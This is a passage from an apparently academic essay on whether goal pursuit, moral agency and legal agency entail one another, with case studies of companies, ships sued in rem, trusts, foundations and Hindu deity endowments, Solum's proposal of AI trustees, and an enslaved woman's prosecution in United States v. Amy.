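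As evidence for premise 2, List cites compliance departments and ethics committees. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if others can challenge its actions with moral reasons and expect reasons in return. For example, people can write to a supermarket that buys from a supplier using child labour, and the supermarket may reply, investigate and drop the supplier. Nobody can challenge a dog with moral reasons and expect reasons back. An ethics committee is evidence for the premise only if its objections sometimes stop profitable deals, since it may exist only for the annual report.

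A critic might add that a company responds to moral reasons only because the people in it do. List replies that this doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds to such reasons, since different mechanisms can produce the same capacity.

The reply is fair up to a point, because a person's grasp of moral reasons also depends on parts, such as neurons, that don't grasp them. But a company's parts include moral agents, so someone who refuses to blame the company can still blame the people in it.

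Premise 3 looks doubtful because a company acts only through human beings. Pettit replies with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. When the glass cracks, a particular molecule breaks it, but the boiling also explains the crack because it made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the ferry company's procedures made it likely that some crew would eventually sail with the doors open. If the man asleep in his cabin had been awake that day, someone else might have slept through another sailing. The company had a kind of control that no crew member had, since it could have changed the procedures.

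Individuals can still be responsible for a company's acts. List holds that members share responsibility when they knowingly carry out the act, authorise it, or design the organisation that produces it.

English law now has an offence that fits this reasoning. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director. Green reports in *The story of corporate manslaughter* that two companies faced this charge in the first days of December 2026. The offence comes closer than section 250 to blaming a company for its own faults, but its existence doesn't show that companies deserve blame, because a legislature can be wrong about who does.

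### Acts that begin with people

Manuel Velasquez has been the most persistent critic of corporate moral agency. As Fourie summarises his early argument, actions always originate in a company's members, and the company merely carries out their intentions, although it also shapes them. If the finance director falsifies the accounts, the director's own mind controls the hand that does it. On this view, the company has no mind or hand of its own to start an action, so it can't be the author of the fraud in the way moral responsibility requires.

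Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a central argument for separate corporate agents rests on the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. When three friends carry a piano upstairs, none of them carries it alone, but we don't need to count the group as a fourth carrier. Likewise, no single employee sank the ferry, but it doesn't follow that something other than the employees did.

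He also objects that companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, whereas people have "intrinsic" intentions, which exist in a conscious mind. This can mean that we are speaking by analogy, as when we say that the brewery wants to expand, or that a court or legislature has declared that everyone must treat the company as though it had an intention. The law of attribution fits the second description very well. The judges in *Meridian*, for example, were interpreting a statute when they decided that the company knew what Koo knew.

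The board example makes the argument about origins less convincing. In the version with three premises, the company buys a light that no director thinks it should buy, so it is hard to say whose intention the purchase carries out. Velasquez could answer that each director intended to abide by the vote. That is true, but someone can intend to abide by a vote without intending to buy a light, and the board's procedure turned the first intention into the second. The piano example doesn't help either, because all three friends wanted the piano upstairs.

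The argument about as-if intentions is harder to answer, because the two sides disagree about what an intention is. List thinks that whether something is an agent depends on how its states work together to guide its behaviour, not on what it is made of, and he extends the point to AI systems. Dennett would deny that anything has intrinsic intentions, so he would not count their absence against companies. Someone who believes, with Velasquez, that an intention must exist in a conscious mind will not accept any example of corporate planning as evidence of one. Facts about how boards vote can't settle this, because both sides can accept the same full description of the brewery's behaviour and still disagree.

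Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that corporate moral agency too often comes down to fictions, poor analogies and obvious instrumentalism. The charge of instrumentalism is fair against anyone who calls companies responsible only because fining them is useful. It is less fair against List, who rejects the inference from usefulness to responsibility in the case of the hurricane.

### Whether blame requires guilt

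Even if companies have intentions, premise 4 may be false. Lord Thurlow is supposed to have said in the eighteenth century that a corporation has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. Blaming a friend for breaking a promise partly means wanting him to feel bad about it. A company can publish an apology, but only its staff can feel sorry, and they may not have worked there when the company did wrong.

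List agrees that companies almost certainly have no experiences, but he doesn't think responsibility requires any, because an agent can judge options and act on its judgment without consciousness. He thinks consciousness, or at least the potential for it, is necessary for mattering morally in one's own right. On this view, a company can be a moral agent with no moral status, the reverse of a newborn baby, and dissolving it wrongs nobody unless it harms its workers, customers or owners. French had gone further and called companies full moral persons with the rights of persons, a conclusion List can avoid.

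Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that a company can also have something that plays the same role as guilt. It might acknowledge that it did wrong, treat this as a reason to compensate the victims, and change its procedures to avoid doing it again. If a person did all this without feeling anything, we might find them cold, but we would hardly conclude that they had never been responsible.

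Whether a company is a moral agent depends on what kind of blame one has in mind. Asking the ferry company why it had refused a warning light, and judging its answer to be a bad one, requires only that the company be able to give and act on reasons. Making a wrongdoer suffer because it deserves to requires a wrongdoer that can suffer. A fine doesn't make a company suffer, since any suffering falls on shareholders and employees, many of whom did nothing wrong. In Shoemaker's terms, a company may be answerable without being a fit target for anger. Being answerable is probably enough for moral agency if blame means holding someone to reasons they could have followed, but not for those who think blame is only a performance when its target can't feel guilt.

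For Velasquez, then, every company is a legal agent without moral agency, and a busy airline is as good an example as Larkfield 212 Ltd. For List, a suitably organised company has all three forms of agency, and only some companies lack moral agency. He proposes that regulators license powerful organisations only if they have the structures that moral agency requires, which would be pointless if every organisation already had them. On his view, a trading firm that pursues profit skilfully but has no means of taking a moral objection into account would have goals and full legal powers without being a moral agent.

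## Ships: liability fixed on a thing

Courts hold ships liable, as they do companies, even though neither has a mind. If a freighter sinks a fishing boat, the boat's owner can sue the freighter itself in many countries. The court papers name the ship as the defendant, and if the claim succeeds, the court can sell the ship to pay for the damage. Some judges have said the ship itself did wrong, while others think suing a ship is just an indirect way of suing its owner. Whether a ship is a legal agent depends largely on which view is right.

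### How to sue a ship

Lawyers call a claim against a thing an action in rem, and a claim against a person an action in personam. Suppose a freighter worth £3 million does £5 million of damage to a ferry. The ferry's owner issues a claim naming the freighter and asks the court to arrest it, which means nobody may move it. The freighter's owner or insurer often then offers security so that the ship can sail.

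The outcome depends on whether the freighter's owner comes to court, as Corcione (2013) explains in *Bring the vessel to court*. An owner who appears and loses can be personally liable for the whole £5 million. If nobody appears, the court can sell the freighter, but the ferry's owner then gets at most £3 million, minus any claims that rank higher. Existing claims against the freighter become claims on the sale money. The English judge George Jessel remarked in 1881 that a claimant could get judgment against a ship without ever naming a person.

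The procedure is useful because ships move, and their owners may have no other property within the court's reach. A collision also creates a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the ship at the moment of the accident and stays with it when ownership changes. Someone who buys the freighter a month later could lose it over a collision they had nothing to do with.

### The pilot whom the law imposed

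The steamship *China* was leaving New York on 15 July 1863 with a licensed harbour pilot in charge. New York law required the master of a foreign ship to take a licensed pilot or pay the fee anyway, and gave the first pilot to offer his services a right to the job. Just outside Sandy Hook, the *China* hit and sank the brig *Kentucky*. The *China*'s crew had obeyed the pilot's orders, and nobody disputed that the collision was entirely his fault.

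The *Kentucky*'s owners sued the steamship, whose owners answered that they weren't liable for the mistakes of a pilot the law had forced on them. English courts would have accepted this defence, because they held that a ship was liable only if its owners were. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The China* (1869), Justice Swayne agreed that the owners had been compelled to take the pilot, since a fee for refusing one differs from a prison sentence only in degree, but he still held the ship liable. In his view the lien came from maritime law, not from the rules that make employers pay for their servants' mistakes. He added that a claim against the pilot alone would often be worthless, because few pilots could pay for the damage, especially after the worst accidents.

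Swayne also used arguments that fit this reasoning less well: the owners paid the pilot, the pilot worked for the ship's benefit, and the master could remove him. If these facts made the pilot something like an employee, the ship did not need to be liable separately from its owners. Justice Clifford, joined by Justice Field, took roughly this view. He thought that the master could have paid the fee and kept command, so the law had not really compelled anything. Clifford's reading makes the case look like ordinary attribution, whereas on Swayne's the ship was liable for someone its owners had no choice about.

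Parliament later reached the same practical result in England without treating the ship itself as at fault. The Pilotage Act 1913 made shipowners answerable for compulsory pilots as though the owners had chosen them.

### A vessel that "acts and speaks by the master"

By the time of the *China*, American judges had been describing ships as offenders for at least fifty years. The best-known statement of this view comes from Chief Justice John Marshall in *United States v. The Little Charles* (1818), a Virginia circuit court case. The schooner had left North Carolina in January 1808, supposedly for Charleston, while an embargo banned voyages to foreign ports. When it reached Norfolk, its master swore in a report to customs that it had loaded its cargo at Antigua. The trial court refused to consider the report because the master was not a party to the case.

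Marshall allowed the master's report to count against the vessel. He conceded that wood, iron and sails can't break the law by themselves, but reasoned that the crew put them in motion under the master's direction, so the vessel "acts and speaks by the master".

Later judges have quoted this as a general theory of ships, but Marshall needed it only to admit a document as evidence. He also had the more ordinary reason that the owner had picked the master and that reporting the voyage was part of the master's job. A director's signature binds a company for much the same reason.

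That ordinary reason was much weaker in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. The Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). The brig left New York in June 1840 on what its owners thought was a trading voyage to the Pacific. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, stopped other vessels and fired at them. His men took a jar of sweetmeats, a dog and $20 from a Portuguese ship. Nunez had demanded the money as payment for the shot he had fired at the ship. The government admitted that the owners had never authorised or even contemplated any of this.

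The owners lost the brig anyway. Justice Story, writing for the Supreme Court, quoted Marshall and said that the piracy statute treated the vessel as the offender, whatever its owners had done. He also argued, on practical grounds, that seizing ships was the only adequate way to suppress such offences or compensate the victims. The owners got their cargo back because the statute mentioned only vessels and courts generally spared the cargo of innocent owners. Treating the ship as the guilty party would also suggest this result, but Story did not rely on that reasoning.

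In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Barnstable* (1901), the crew didn't work for the shipowner. A British company had chartered (leased) the steamship *Barnstable* to the Boston Fruit Company for three years at £550 a month, and the fruit company hired the officers and crew. In January 1896 the ship collided with the schooner *Fortuna* off Cape Cod. The schooner was a total loss, and nine of its crew drowned. Both companies accepted that the *Barnstable* had been at fault and disputed only which of them should pay.

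The Supreme Court described the ship as "in some sense" a principal, liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it. But it held that, between the two companies, the fruit company had to bear the loss because its crew had caused it. The damages were about £4,400, equal to eight months' hire. If the fruit company had gone bankrupt, the British owner would have had to bear that loss, even though it had never employed the crew.

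### Whether the real defendant is the owner

Under the personification theory, the ship is the wrongdoer and therefore the true defendant. Under the procedural theory, arresting the ship is only a way to make its owner come to court and pay. Corcione notes that the United States is almost alone in keeping the personification theory. In *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902), the US Supreme Court wrote that a ship gains a personality at its launch and becomes "competent to contract".

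The House of Lords chose the second theory in the *Indian Grace* case. The ship was carrying munitions from Sweden to India in 1987 when a fire broke out in one of its holds, and the crew threw part of the cargo overboard. According to CaseMine's summary of *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, the cargo's owners sued in India over the missing items and won about £7,200. They also brought an action in rem in England for about £2.6 million over the whole cargo.

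A British statute of 1982 generally stops anyone who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party again on the same claim. The cargo's owners argued that the parties were different because they had sued a company in India and a ship in England. The House of Lords rejected this argument on 16 October 1997, holding that the shipping company was the real defendant in both cases (*Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, 1997).

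Lord Steyn thought the ship's personality had always been a fiction, and he traced lawyers' need for it to a rivalry between courts. For centuries the common law courts had issued writs to stop the Admiralty Court from hearing claims against people. The writs did not cover claims against ships, so admiralty lawyers had good reason to insist that the ship was the defendant.

The claimants' choice of ship also supports him. They had served their writ on a sister ship of the *Indian Grace*, which English law allows for some claims. The sister ship had not damaged the munitions, so suing it makes sense only as a way to reach the company that owned both ships. This argument doesn't apply to maritime liens, however, because a lien for a collision binds only the ship that was in the collision.

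Some Australian judges have resisted Lord Steyn's view. In *Comandate Marine Corp v Pan Australia Shipping* (2006), Justice Allsop said that an action in rem, when it begins, is against the ship and not against a person. He warned that treating it as an action against the owner would make it "a dangerous lottery" for people with claims against ships. One of the other two judges agreed with him, and the third left the question open.

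Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, wants Australian law to go further and allow claims against a ship even when its owner is not liable. The High Court ruled out such claims in *The Lastrigoni* (1974). Cremean traces this rule to an 1893 case in which a ship's master sought to recover his expenses. Lord Watson needed only to decide that this master had no lien, but he said in passing that no lien could ever arise except for an owner's personal debt. Within months the Privy Council had to allow for ships that change owners after a collision, since the ship is still bound even though the new owner owes nothing.

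This allowance is not enough to prove Cremean's point, because the Privy Council said in the same judgment that the lien depends on negligence by the ship's owners at the time or by their servants. A claim that arises from a person's fault can still follow the property to a new owner, as a mortgage can when the borrower sells the house. Cremean's better evidence is *The Lemington*, an English case of 1874 in which the court enforced a lien although charterers had complete control of the ship. *The Lastrigoni* remains the law in Australia for now. Cremean agrees that the ship's personality is a fiction but thinks its separate liability is real.

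### Revenge, security and efficiency

*Early Forms of Liability* (1881), by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, gives a much older explanation, tracing a ship's liability back to revenge. In the Book of Exodus, people must stone an ox that gores someone to death, but its owner goes unpunished. The Athenians banished stones and pieces of steel that had killed people. In early Roman law, someone harmed by an animal or slave had a claim against whoever was the owner at the time of the lawsuit, and the owner could either surrender the animal or slave or pay. Holmes thought that surrender came first, and that payment began as a way of buying off the victim's revenge.

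In England a thing that caused a death became a deodand, which the king could take for pious uses. If a man fell out of a tree and died, the tree was forfeit. The owner's innocence was no defence, so a man could lose his sword because somebody else had killed with it. Judges paid particular attention to whether the object had been moving, and Holmes called the ship "the most living of inanimate things".

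His history explains two odd features of maritime law: the claim follows the ship to a new owner, and a shipowner could often escape further liability by giving up the ship, however much damage it had done. Both rules make sense if people originally wanted the ship itself, but they would be strange if the debt had been the owner's from the start.

Holmes didn't think that the rule had survived through habit alone. When the owner is abroad, the ship may be the only security within reach, and seizing it is easier than sending the victim to look for justice in a foreign court. He believed that old rules often outlive their original reasons and acquire new ones. (His evidence for this particular ancestry is thinner than his confidence suggests. He called the link between deodands and collision claims only "most likely", and conceded that someone could trace many of the rules to the seizure of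 things as security.)

The modern reasons have had a mixed reception. Burke, in *Maritime Liens*, says liens encourage people to extend credit to ships, but he also quotes Judge Learned Hand, who objected that a fiction is no good reason for "taking one man's property to satisfy another man's wrong". Unlike the owner of the *Barnstable*, who had at least chosen its charterer and could have insisted on insurance, the owners of the *China* had not chosen their pilot. Swayne answered that they had chosen to send their ship to New York, where the law required a pilot.

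*In Defense of Unpopular Virtues* (Davies 2000) defends personification for contracts to carry cargo. A charterer, rather than the shipowner, often issues the bill of lading, which sets out the terms for carrying the goods. American law treats the ship as having ratified the bill once the cargo is on board. If a cargo of coffee arrives soaked in seawater, its buyer can then proceed against the ship, even though the shipowner never agreed to the contract. Davies argues that this is efficient because it puts liability on those best placed to work out where it belongs. The owner has the charter, while the buyer may not know who hired the ship from whom.

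This is a good reason to let the buyer arrest the ship, but it isn't evidence that the ship did anything. Someone could accept the whole argument and still say that the law is using the ship as collateral.

### Liability with very little capacity

Under the procedural theory, the liability always belongs to someone other than the ship. Under the American theory, a ship formally incurs liability by its own acts, because the law counts the conduct of a master, a pilot or a charterer's crew as the ship's fault and holds the ship liable for it.

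A ship can be held liable, but it has few other legal capacities. Unlike a company, it owns nothing, so claims against it can be paid only by selling it. If the sale raises more than the claims, the rest goes to the former owner. The sale also clears the old claims from the ship, although a change of household would not clear a person's debts.

If the law stopped treating Larkfield 212 Ltd and the *China* as persons, lawmakers would have to decide who owned Larkfield's land and who owed its debts, because both had been the company's alone. The *China* would still belong to its owners, and courts could reach nearly all the results above by treating a ship as security for harm done by anyone lawfully in charge of it. Forfeiture for piracy would need a second rule, since it punishes as well as compensates, but that could also be a rule about property.

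So even in the United States, a ship is at best a marginal legal agent, because it can be liable but has almost no capacity to change its legal position. Slaves in the American South were also liable but unable to contract, but they were people, and the law punished them for their own acts. A ship is more like the forfeited sword, which few people would call a legal agent. Marshall's argument that the crew puts the ship in motion doesn't distinguish a ship from a sword, because a swordsman also puts his sword in motion.

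If ships count as legal agents, they are another counterexample to the claim that legal agency entails moral agency, since a ship can't respond to moral reasons. Larkfield is a clearer counterexample, and it doesn't depend on whether ships count as legal agents.

### Ships with and without crews

It is harder to say whether a ship pursues goals. A steamship bound for Liverpool corrects for wind and current, goes round a storm, and can put in at another harbour if the first is closed. That is enough for Bennett's unity condition, which a thermostat fails. But the ship does all this because of its crew, whom a court does not arrest or sell with it. The system that pursues the goal includes the crew, while only the hull and its equipment are liable, so a crewed ship is a poor test of whether legal agency requires goals.

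An engineless barge is a better example of something that has no goals but can be held liable. If a charterer's workers moor it carelessly and it drifts into a yacht, the rule in *The Barnstable* would make the barge liable for their negligence.

A fully autonomous freighter would separate liability from goals in another way. Suppose that software on board plans the route, avoids other traffic and picks a new port when necessary. The ship that a court can arrest then contains the system that pursues the destination. The freighter hits a yacht because a technician working for the charterer loaded an out-of-date chart. If the charterer then switches off the software and has the ship towed to a quay, the ship stops pursuing goals, but the lien remains and an American court can still sell it. Under the procedural theory, the software would work the same way, but any liability would belong to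 a person or company.

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been preparing rules for such vessels. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary code in 2026 and to have a mandatory one in force from 2032. The organization distinguishes remotely steered ships from fully autonomous ones, whose own systems make the decisions. A joint working group of its committees has taken the position that every such ship should have a human master, who may be on shore but must be able to intervene. Under rules like these, a ship with nobody on board would still have a master to act and speak for it.

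The hardest case would be a collision in which nobody was careless. In all the American cases above, somebody had been negligent or had broken the law, and the judges treated that person's fault as the ship's. Suppose instead that the freighter's owner, its programmers and the master on shore had all taken proper care, but the software misjudged a gap that a competent sailor would have judged correctly. Collision claims generally require fault, so a court would have to dismiss the claim, change the rule, or hold the ship's own navigation to the standard of a competent sailor. Holding the ship to that standard would make it liable for something that was not first a person's fault, which would bring it closer to being a legal agent than the *China* was. The court still wouldn't have to suppose that the ship knew it had done something wrong.

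## Trusts: a purpose and a fund with no agent of their own

Under traditional English and American law, nobody can sue a scholarship trust, because a trust is a relationship between people and not a separate legal person. This is so even though the trust has a name, a bank balance and a written aim, and may outlive everyone who set it up. By contrast, a claimant in many countries can sue a ship by name, although the ship owns nothing.

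### How a scholarship fund works

A trust begins when someone, the settlor, gives property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must use it for other people (the beneficiaries) or for a purpose. Suppose Margaret Hale gives £300,000 to Priya and Tom, on trust to help students from her town through university. They name it the Hale Scholarship Fund and invest the money at 4%, which pays for four grants of £3,000 a year. Priya and Tom own the £300,000, but they can't spend it on themselves. They aren't Hale's agents in the legal sense, because she has no general right to tell them what to do with the money.

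When the fund needs a website, Priya and Tom sign the contract as its trustees. A charity of this kind can't make contracts in its own name, and its trustees are personally liable for what it does, according to *Registering a charity*, a guide from the accountants' body ICAEW. If nobody pays the web designer, she sues Priya and Tom. They can normally take the money from the fund, but if it doesn't have enough, they owe the rest from their own money unless the contract protects them.

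Jersey has softened this rule by statute. Someone who knows they are dealing with a trustee can claim only against the trust property, as Collas Crill's *Investec v Glenalla* (2018) explains. The claim is still against the trustee, so the statute protects trustees without making the trust a legal person.

Suppose Tom spends £20,000 of the fund on a conservatory. He has to put the money back, and Priya may have to as well if she signed the cheques without looking. People can blame Tom, and perhaps Priya, but it would make no sense to blame the fund, which is what Tom took. If Tom hires a Rolls-Royce in the Hale Fund's name, the hire firm's claim is against Tom, whereas the company whose secretary hired Rolls-Royces for himself had to pay for them.

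### A trust that can be a defendant

Some bodies called trusts are legal persons and others are not, and this difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Americold Realty Trust v. ConAgra Foods, Inc.* (2016). In 1991 a fire in an underground warehouse destroyed food belonging to several companies. They later sued the warehouse's owner, by then called Americold Realty Trust, in a Kansas court. Americold moved the case to a federal court and won there. The federal court could hear the case only if the two sides were citizens of different states, and an appeals court then asked which states Americold was a citizen of.

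Americold argued that anything called a trust has the citizenship of its trustees alone. Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous court, answered that this is true only when the trustees sue or are sued in their own names, as they are in a traditional trust. Such a trust was never "a thing that could be haled into court". But Maryland law treats a real estate investment trust such as Americold as a separate legal entity that can sue and be sued. Americold therefore had the citizenship of its members, including its shareholders. Nobody had recorded their citizenship, so Americold lost the judgment it had won.

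A body can be a person for one legal purpose and not for another. Americold was a separate entity under Maryland law, but it had only the citizenship of its members. Federal law makes a corporation a citizen in its own right.

### The same fund in other legal forms

In Delaware, founders can choose whether their trust is a separate legal entity. Under the Delaware Code's *Treatment of Delaware Statutory Trusts*, a trust that files a certificate with the state is one unless its certificate and its governing document provide otherwise. It can sue and be sued, and creditors can seize its property as they could a corporation's. Its trustees are not normally personally liable to outsiders. *A Road Less Common* (Peterson and Bomalaski, 2025) describes it as the form of choice for American investment funds, but the statute also allows non-profit activities. If Hale had used this form, even with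 the same money, trustees and students, the web designer would have sued the fund, and Priya's savings would have been safe.

Many countries outside the common-law tradition use foundations for this job. A German foundation is a legal person that has a purpose but no members and owns its own fund. The idea goes back to Roman law. In its judgment on the disputed religious site at Ayodhya, the Supreme Court of India (2019) describes how, from the fifth century, a Roman who left property to the sick or the poor could create a new owner, such as the hospital or the poorhouse. It also quotes a Bombay judge who in 1888 called the need for a trust in such cases a modern peculiarity of English law.

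That judge was deciding a case about a Hindu temple. Hindus had long dedicated land and money to the worship of a deity, and colonial courts needed to know who owned them. If the temple's managers were the owners, they could sell the land and keep the proceeds. The courts held that the deity was the owner, with a human manager, the shebait, to act for it.

In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), three brothers in Calcutta took year-long turns worshipping a family idol. One wanted to move it to his own house for his turn, and another objected. A lawyer had argued that the brothers' father could have thrown the family's idols into the river if he liked, but the Privy Council rejected the idea that an idol is mere property. It called the idol a "juristic entity", compared its manager to the manager of an infant heir's estate, and held that "the will of the idol in regard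 to location must be respected". Because each brother had his own interest in the result, it wanted the lower court to appoint someone disinterested to speak for the idol.

According to the Supreme Court of India, the legal person is the pious purpose behind the gift, and the idol is its material form. This explains some decisions that would be puzzling if the idol itself were the person. In one, a river had washed away a temple and its idol, but the endowment survived, so the manager still held the land for the worship of the deity. In another, a man who died in 1890 had validly left property for the worship of an image of Kali that nobody consecrated until 1894.

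| Arrangement | Who owns the fund | Whom a creditor sues |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional English trust | The trustees | The trustees |
| Delaware statutory trust, in its usual form | The trust | The trust |
| German foundation | The foundation | The foundation |
| Endowment of a Hindu deity | The deity | The deity, through its manager |

Under all four, people can look after a fund and spend it on a fixed purpose. Whether there is an extra legal person depends on which forms the legal system offers and which one the founder picks. A Madras judge remarked in 1904 that the law could just as well have made the community of worshippers the owner, with no practical difference.

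The choice isn't arbitrary, since it determines who bears a loss and whose claims survive. In the Ayodhya case the court accepted the deity as a person but refused to treat the land itself as one, because doing so would have extinguished every rival claim to the land purely because of what devotees believed, as the journalist Satya Prakash reported. The court was worried about the other claimants, and its decision didn't depend on what an idol or a plot of land can do.

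It is less clear whether the idol is a legal *agent*. The comparison with an infant heir suggests that the idol only holds rights, like Kurki's Mari, while someone else manages them. But the Privy Council also wrote of the idol acting through its guardian, which is closer to how a company acts through its directors. The two readings differ in whether the law counts the guardian's act as the idol's own, not in how much control the idol has over events.

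### Having a purpose and pursuing one

The document that sets out the Hale Fund's purpose has no effect unless somebody acts on it. It is like a card reading "20 degrees" on the wall of a cold room, which stays cold until somebody reads the card and turns on the heating. A thermostat's set point, by contrast, helps to determine when the switch closes. If Priya and Tom die in the same accident, the Fund's purpose remains just as clear, but nobody reads the students' applications until new trustees take over.

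Courts enforce a trust document, which gives it a force the card lacks. If the trustees stray from the purpose, a judge can order them back to it or replace them. One could describe this as negative feedback, with the stated purpose as the set point and the misspent money as the error. That description seems to fit the whole system of trustees, regulators and judges, and perhaps that system does pursue the education of students from Hale's town, but the Hale Fund is not that system. The trustees might also form a group agent, as a company's board might, but then the goal would belong to the group, and a new set of trustees could drop it without changing the document.

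A traditional trust therefore has none of the three forms of agency, so it can't refute any of the six entailments. A Delaware statutory trust that everyone has forgotten is a more useful case, because it can still own property and be sued for its debts even though nothing in it pursues a goal. It is in the same position as Larkfield 212 Ltd, though its purpose clause makes the lack of goals easier to miss.

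### Whether an AI could be the trustee

A traditional trust can function without being a legal person only because its trustee is one. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could serve as trustee, and imagined three stages. At first, a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns while a human trustee checks its work. Later, the program invests better than people do, settlors instruct trustees to follow its advice, and one human, who does little but sign documents, can handle tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor appoints no human trustee, to save the fee or to avoid the risk of embezzlement.

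Solum starts with a trust that is easy to administer because it holds only publicly traded investments and has explicit instructions for events such as a beneficiary's death. Even so, a trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program serving as trustee has no money. Solum proposes insurance, which might cost less for a program than for a person. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court can't jail a program.

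Solum argues that whether this matters depends on why we punish trustees. If the aim is to deter theft, a program that can't steal doesn't need deterring, which is a reason to prefer it. (He concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, so this reply applies only to limited programs.) If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it may make no sense to punish a program. Solum admits that this leaves a deep problem, because our idea of a competent person is tied to responsibility and desert. But companies serve as trustees too, and it is just as uncertain whether they can deserve punishment. The beneficiaries mainly need their money back, and insurance can provide that whether or not anyone is to blame.

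Solum's other main objection is that following rules, however elaborate, isn't the same as exercising judgment, and a trustee needs judgment to notice when the instructions no longer serve the trust's purpose. In an example he borrows, a settlor orders the trustee to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. A court would tell the trustee to stop buying them, but Solum imagines the program buying more because the price is low, much as the overtrained mice kept pressing a lever that only delayed their drink.

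Careful drafting can prevent some of these failures, and a human could step in when the program gets stuck, provided the program can detect this. Solum thought in 1992 that machines able to handle complex new situations would not arrive soon. Today's language models can readily explain why nobody should buy the bonds of a fallen government. Noticing the problem unprompted while running ten thousand trusts would be a harder test.

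Some decisions also require a sense of fairness. Suppose a trust of £300,000 pays its income to a widow for life and then passes to her son. One portfolio yields 3% in income and grows by 3% a year, while another yields 5% and grows by 1%. Now suppose the widow falls ill and needs more money. The second portfolio would pay her £6,000 more in the first year but leave her son about £176,000 less after 20 years. The trustee must be impartial between them, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine what that requires. Solum accepts that an AI could match a human trustee here only if it could make moral judgments, though a trust with a single beneficiary would avoid the issue.

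Lawsuits raise a similar difficulty, because a trustee must decide when to settle and judge whether the lawyers are wasting the fund. Solum replies that human trustees often make these decisions badly, and that the trust's terms could let the AI rely on its lawyers' advice or hand over to a human until the case ends.

Solum, however, found no legal category of trustee for simple trusts only, so an AI would have to be fit to run trusts in general before the law let it run a simple one. Yet the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law that he cites, lists infants and insane people among those who may serve. He suggests that the law could create a limited kind of trustee for AI systems, as long as the trust could still be managed if an unexpected lawsuit arose.

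Solum thinks it would be odd to call a human the real trustee of thousands of trusts in which that human never had to do anything, even if the human was there to take the hard decisions. He compares the AI to a friend who agrees to look after a family's trust and to hand it over if serious trouble arises. If none does, nobody would say that some unnamed lawyer had been the trustee all along.

The comparison works well for the daily work but less well for liability. A friend who hands over the trust is still liable for losses she carelessly caused beforehand, and she can pay from her savings, whereas the AI has only its insurance. If that didn't cover the losses and the law made the human backup pay the difference, the backup would be in much the same position as Priya, who may owe money for a conservatory she never ordered.

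## Which inferences between the three senses fail, and which survives

A thing can have or lack each of the three forms of agency, so there are eight possible combinations. A competent adult has all three, and a traditional trust has none. The table gives an example of each combination for which one exists.

| Pursues goals | Moral agent | Legal agent | Example | Is the example disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
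| Yes | Yes | Yes | A competent adult | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | An enslaved person; a well-run club that is not a legal person | Yes, because criminal law could reach both |
| Yes | No | Yes | A firm that trades skilfully but can't take a moral objection into account | Yes, by those who deny that firms have goals |
| Yes | No | No | A rat | Only on demanding accounts of goals |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | |
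| No | Yes | No | None | |
| No | No | Yes | Larkfield 212 Ltd; an engineless barge | The barge is, but Larkfield hardly |
| No | No | No | A traditional trust | No |

Fourie's typology also has eight cells, but it sorts agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, and labels each combination conventional, contested or controversial. An ordinary adult appears in it twice, once as a moral agent and once as a legal one, so the typology can't show whether anything could be one without being the other.

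Each of the six entailments rules out two rows of the table. If goal pursuit entailed moral agency, for example, the rows for the rat and the amoral trading firm would be empty. One good example from either row refutes the claim, so the rat is enough even if the firm is doubtful.

### Four entailments that fail easily

The rat shows that goal-directed agency entails neither moral nor legal agency. Followers of Davidson will object that a creature without language can't act intentionally. Even if they are right, a German six-year-old shows that goal-directed agency doesn't entail legal agency. She talks and acts for reasons, but she can't make a contract or commit a crime, and she generally isn't liable for harm. A counterexample for moral agency is harder to find, because it has to be someone who has language but no grasp of moral reasons. Some philosophers describe psychopaths this way,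 while others think psychopaths understand enough to deserve blame. So on Davidson's account, it is uncertain whether goal-directed agency entails moral agency.

Larkfield, the shelf company that does nothing, shows that legal agency entails neither goal pursuit nor moral agency. A ship is a weaker example because anyone who thinks suing a ship is just a way of suing its owner will reject it.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the same method on a different pair of ideas, moral status and legal agency. It calls them "logically independent" because animals may have only the first and companies only the second. But neither example can show that moral agency doesn't entail legal agency, because animals aren't moral agents and companies can act in law. A counterexample would have to be a moral agent who can't act in law, and the best place to look is among people whose legal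 powers the state has taken away.

### Amy and the stolen letter

Amy was an enslaved woman in Patrick County, Virginia. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a Virginia circuit court jury found that she had stolen a letter from the post office at Union Furnace. A federal statute of 1825 set a prison term of two to ten years for "any person" who did this. Her owner's lawyer, John Howard, argued that the statute didn't apply to her because a slave was not a legal person.

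Howard reasoned that obligations go with rights, so someone with no legal rights could have no legal obligations. A court couldn't fine her, because she could own no money, or take away her liberty, because she had none. If she was entitled to a jury of her peers, he added, the jurors would have to be slaves. Justice Peters later made the reverse inference about the chimpanzee Tommy, from no duties to no rights. (Howard wasn't trying to spare Amy. He said that she ought to be whipped under state law and sent back to work.)

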